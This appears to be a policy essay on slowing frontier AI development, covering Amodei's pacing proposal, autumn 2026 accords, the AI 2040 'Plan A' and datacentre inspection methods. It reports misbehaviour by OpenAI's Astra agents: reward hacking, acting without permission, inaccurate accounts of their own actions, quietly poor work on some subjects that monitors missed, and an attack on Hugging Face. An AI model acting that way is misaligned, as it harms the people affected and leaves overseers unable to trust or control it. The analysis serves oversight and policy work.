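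Restarting within three days looks hasty in hindsight, but OpenAI may have believed it had fixed the problem, since nobody had seen agents organise on this scale before. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, another LessWrong post, criticises the company's account for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether staff felt rushed or misjudged the danger.

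Haste probably had more to do with misbehaviour turning into a break-in than with the models' willingness to misbehave. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for about ten years, and every developer of frontier models still struggles with it. More time would let staff close more loopholes in the training tasks, but new loopholes keep appearing as tasks are added and models become more capable. The cause of Astra's reluctance to help with safety research is unconfirmed. The behaviour had already developed by the time OpenAI noticed it on 20 August, and the model launched on 3 September, which left little time to investigate before release.

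OpenAI also chose to delay a model. In September it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model sometimes carried on without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. An unhurried developer would face the same trade-off, but competition still affects it, because customers want agents that finish difficult jobs and OpenAI was trying to win business customers from Anthropic.

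The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the worst ones, including which motives drove the misbehaviour and how training produced those motives. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover the training. Investigators could also estimate how many more weeks of work would have prevented each failure, though the estimates would be partly guesswork.

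A company could get firmer numbers from an experiment in which it made several copies of one pre-trained model and randomly assigned them to a hurried group or a careful group. Staff would have one week to check the training tasks and graders for the hurried group. For the careful group, they would have three months to remove impossible tasks, close loopholes and try different kinds of alignment training. Both groups would receive the same computing power and train to the same level of capability. Outside evaluators would then test all the copies on situations the company had not seen. If the hurried models cheated in 12% of runs and the careful ones in 3%, the extra time would have prevented three-quarters of the cheating. If both cheated equally often, the company would need better methods more than extra time.

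The same approach could test whether a developer would notice misalignment. One team would train hidden faults into some models, and other teams would have either a week or three months to identify those models. The faults should include a tendency to quietly do poor work on certain subjects, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this in Astra.

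## Whether the race can be slowed without creating greater dangers

A developer that wants to spend three months checking its training instead of one week needs some assurance that its rivals will not use the time to overtake it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they all slow down. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Models can now deceive people and attack computers, so researchers have something to study, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

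He argued for acting quickly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet by hijacking its computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### The pacing proposal

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

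1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that each side complies.

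Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. For the third step, Amodei described four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

Amodei's main competitors responded warmly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk had a business interest in good relations with Anthropic, which rents a lot of datacentre capacity from him. Alberto noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

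The second step may violate competition law. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. A pact to train models more slowly could fall under the same ban, so Amodei wants a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the rules would protect Anthropic and other established developers because new companies could not afford to comply.

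Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey the same law have not made a pact. Amodei also considers regulation the most effective method, because it covers companies that would never volunteer. He wants voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass. An antitrust waiver would be harder to abuse if it covered only precautions that a public agency had approved and left the companies competing on price. Newcomers would still face the cost of compliance, though a law could exempt any company whose models were well behind the frontier.

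### What followed by December

Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA. Under the more generous terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, METR's six embedded staff can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the withheld material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish.

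OpenAI announced its own arrangements in mid-November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because protecting trade secrets makes that access expensive and annoying to provide. Both companies also choose their evaluators, who may hesitate to offend a company that could decline to renew the arrangement. A public agency could choose the evaluators instead.

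Governments and companies also reached several agreements that autumn. None of them limits how fast AI may advance.

| Agreement | Who made it | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | President Trump and six technology executives | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of each company's board |
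| US–China dialogue, September | Trump and Xi Jinping | A channel for communicating about AI incidents, and talks on risks and benefits |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Shenzhen summit, November | Trump and Xi | No major military operation without a human being involved |

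Nobody can enforce the White House accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open whether its measures should later become law. The heads of Google, Meta and xAI signed it, so it at least covers the main American developers.

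The Paris Call binds its signers even less. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the words "where appropriate" let each signer decide when outside testing is needed. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. A company that signed and slowed down would therefore have no assurance that Google, one of its closest competitors, would also slow down.

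The talks between the United States and China have been modest but practical. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Shenzhen agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans could make the handover of the armed forces to AI described in *AI 2027* less likely, but Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

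### Whether anything has slowed

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. It would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the federal rules.

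The most specific proposal is the speed limit, a required wait before a new model may work on future ones. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and exempts safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast its AI worked, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The rule would matter little while each generation takes months to build, but a great deal if that time shrank to days. It would not limit the size of each improvement, and a company could keep using its older models during the wait.

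By early December, no public evidence showed that the frontier as a whole had slowed. Anthropic had postponed its next training run and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Its researchers could still use unreleased models, subject to the 14-day rule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this finding covers only the period before the postponement, so later measurements may differ.

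Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. In January Amodei had said he would prefer to pause if all his competitors did, so it is unclear how much he would still object if China joined.

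### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, favours a much longer slowdown. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends this deal, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. It wrote a scenario because it thinks most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

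Governments would first forbid runaway AI self-improvement to gain time. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but would keep customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries could then catch up, until dozens of companies had reached the frontier. Finally, each side would be able to destroy the other's new datacentres if the deal collapsed.

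Publishing research would weaken several pressures that drive OpenBrain in AI 2027. A company would gain little by hurrying if its rivals could soon read about its methods. Outside researchers could look for flaws in its safety work, and the public could see what values it was giving its AI.

Under Plan A, the two governments sign the deal in 2029, a year before companies would otherwise have fully automated AI research. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when it outperforms top human experts, and then governments hold it at that level. Large numbers of these AIs work on alignment. If they do not solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely. The paper puts the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20%.

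### Checking datacentres and finding hidden ones

Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, without a world regulator running the system. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large datacentres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and each new datacentre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1% more.

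Inspectors could check the number of chips against manufacturers' records, but they would also have to know what the chips were doing, which is harder to establish. The New Indian Express points out that a datacentre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei compares his speed limit to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, but those were easier to verify because satellites could count missile launchers.

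Inspectors working inside data centres could use equipment that restricts traffic between groups of chips. This would make large pre-training runs impractical, since they require thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but would still allow ordinary use, which needs only a small group of chips to serve a customer. It would work less well against reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

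Inspectors could also require a datacentre to keep encrypted records of its work, then choose some jobs at random and repeat them on chips that both sides trust. The checking system would report only whether the results matched, which would protect customers and model weights. If a datacentre had falsified one job in 1,000, repeating 5,000 jobs would catch at least one false record 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.999^5,000). A fairly small sample could therefore be enough, provided the operator had recorded every job and the checking chips could be trusted. The system is still a plan, and Kokotajlo urges engineers to start building and testing monitoring devices.

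Random checks cannot find an undeclared datacentre, so governments would have to look for missing chips, unexplained electricity use, cooling equipment and specialists who had disappeared from public work. They would also rely on spies and whistleblowers. Present controls work poorly, as Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China shows. But smugglers now have to evade only American restrictions. Under Plan A, China would also have promised to account for the chips, and a large unexplained shortage would be grounds for inspection.

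Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the public ones. That seems likely early in the deal, but he expects the world's computing power to increase 10 or even 100 times during it, which would make cheating more dangerous. After a 100-fold increase, a covert project with 1% of the total would have as much computing power as the whole world had when the deal began. It could also read everyone else's published research. Inspections would need to keep improving so that the share of chips left undetected shrank as the total grew.

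### China might refuse, or cheat

Many opponents of a slowdown assume that China is racing towards superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputed this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China's leaders were seeking superintelligence to gain decisive power over other countries. Their policies focused more on using AI throughout the economy. He warned that Americans could create a race by talking about one.

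Some evidence fits his view. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to buy all it could. But Beijing may have ordered few because it wants to stop depending on American suppliers. Some Chinese companies are also openly ambitious, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The government's priorities could also change if American models started to threaten its security.

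At the September summit, Xi said that the United States and China should ensure AI development is "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. This is weak evidence that he would accept inspections, because he gave up nothing by saying it. Trump, not Xi, publicly ruled out a slowdown. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind.

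Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so slowing American companies would slow them too. Suppose America leads by six months of progress at the present pace and then slows to half speed. China would catch up in 12 months if it continued at America's old pace, but in 24 months if the lack of newer American models to learn from cut its pace by a quarter.

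America could therefore start slowing down without China, but it could not continue alone for the decade that Plan A requires. Mowshowitz is more optimistic, because he thinks China would struggle to push the frontier much further after catching up. The tighter chip controls that Amodei wants would also give America more time, but they would make it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown was not just a way to keep it behind.

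Kokotajlo cites the Second World War as evidence that distrustful governments can cooperate. American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the project to build the atomic bomb. But they had a common enemy, and China and the United States would have to see uncontrolled AI as one too. Kokotajlo thinks they have good reason to, because AI endangers the country that owns it far more than a nuclear arsenal does. An American president might be able to become a dictator at home by using superintelligence, but could not do so with nuclear weapons.

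### Computing power would pile up

A failed slowdown could be more dangerous than no slowdown. A pause on dangerous research would not stop companies from building datacentres, so if it collapsed after several years, developers would resume the race with 10 or 100 times as much computing power. AI might then improve too fast for anyone to react.

Plan A would address this by destroying the datacentres built since the deal began, which would return both sides to roughly where they started. *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It would also discourage cheating, since a government that broke the agreement would lose most of its computing power.

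A government that threatened to destroy new datacentres might be unwilling to do it over a serious but ambiguous violation, because the economy would depend on them. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37 because AI and robots do most of the work. If computing power had grown tenfold, 90% of it would be new, and after a hundredfold increase 99% would be. Destroying the new computing power could cut off food distribution, medical care and the payments people live on.

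Governments could make it less dangerous for the deal to end by limiting how much computing power anyone builds while it lasts. The scenario includes tradable permits that keep economic growth to one doubling a year, but that still allows an enormous build-up of computing power. A stricter limit would reduce the danger further, though it would make the deal more expensive to maintain. Researchers would also remember what they had learned about algorithms, so ending the deal would not fully return everyone to where they started.

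### Someone has to control the brake

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei would give regulators the power to shut down AI but does not explain who would restrain them. Freedom Bunker reports that he also fears large companies would write the rules to keep others out. This criticism applies more to Amodei's proposal than to Plan A, because Amodei's proposal could leave a few American companies at the frontier under one government.

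Plan A would spread control among many countries and companies. If research were public, an official would find it harder to give AI a secret loyalty. Kokotajlo compares the result to food, which several companies sell with the ingredients on the label. His plan would still give governments great influence, since they would issue the permits for computing power and decide whom to accuse of cheating. Courts and legislatures would need to be able to overrule those decisions.

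Racing can also concentrate power. Even in AI 2027's slowdown ending, a small committee controls the AI. An agreement that several governments can monitor would probably concentrate power less. But wider access creates another danger. If dozens of companies had expert-level AI, terrorists would have more chances to get help with a biological weapon. Companies could publish how to train a model without publishing its weights, and each could still refuse dangerous requests.

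### The cost of waiting

AI could save many lives, and Amodei takes this seriously. He believes it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, a slowdown that postponed this by one year would lead to 30 million more deaths. In a world of just over 8 billion people, reducing the chance of extinction by a little under 0.4 percentage points would save as many lives on average. Kokotajlo estimates a 70% chance of catastrophe on the present course and 15% under Plan A, which implies a reduction of about 5 points for each year of delay. Even if he overestimated the benefit tenfold, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost. Someone who thinks the risk is zero would expect the delay only to add deaths.

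The comparison counts all deaths equally and leaves out future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for waiting. It also leaves out poverty and illness that AI might relieve sooner without a delay. Kokotajlo thinks people would lose less than the word "slowdown" suggests, because Plan A delays superintelligence but not all useful AI. In his team's scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33. Even if that forecast is far too high, patients would still have access to AI that had already passed its tests, and researchers could use it to look for cures.

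### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to prevent a dangerous lead without first negotiating a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project to build AI that could dominate it. It would start by corrupting training runs or attacking computers and, if that failed, might bomb datacentres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

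The threat of sabotage has the advantage that neither side has to trust the other. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, and it might prefer an agreement that lets it run its datacentres without being attacked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build datacentres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

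A government would have to know when to attack, though, and a datacentre's appearance would reveal little about how capable its AI had become. Attacking too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, but if the government waited for proof, the rival's AI might already be able to defend itself or copy itself elsewhere. Sabotage might also achieve little, as the American cyberattacks do in the scenario *AI 2027*. Two countries could also keep racing just below the level that each expected to provoke an attack, leaving both with too little time for safety.

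Plan A uses a similar threat but adds inspections, so each side would know much more about what the other was building. Inspectors could distinguish a broken monitor from a secret training run before anyone ordered a strike. Sabotage is therefore better suited to enforcing an agreement than to replacing one, and even then a false alarm could be disastrous.

### Trials before a treaty

Governments could test parts of a slowdown without first agreeing to all of it. American and Chinese officials could each open one datacentre and install the same monitoring equipment. A separate team would then try to hide forbidden training among ordinary work, including reinforcement learning disguised as customer service. If inspectors caught nearly every attempt and seldom made false accusations, the case for a larger agreement would be much stronger, but if they regularly missed the hidden training, neither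 country could safely rely on the system.

America could also try one of Kokotajlo's smaller proposals, which would require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. A company that now uses half its computing power for research would have to cut that use by 60%. By the square-root formula, its research output would fall by about 37% if labour stayed the same. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than the speed of progress. But Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", the New Indian Express reports, so evaluators would have to check that companies were not recording research as work for customers.

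A direct limit on the speed of AI development would require better measurements. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration was too wide to show whether the company would have complied with a law allowing up to twice the old pace. Evaluators would need similar access to several developers and tests that were harder to prepare for.

The waiting period would be hardest to keep when a competitor released a better model. If a developer still kept its new model out of research for the full 90 days, and let evaluators confirm this, it would show that a company could follow the rule under commercial pressure. If it asked for an exemption as soon as it fell behind, Congress would have reason to doubt that developers would slow down voluntarily.

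Anthropic could provide useful evidence even sooner. It says it will postpone its next training run beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It could publish in advance the results it requires, let METR check whether it has met them, and begin training only if it has.
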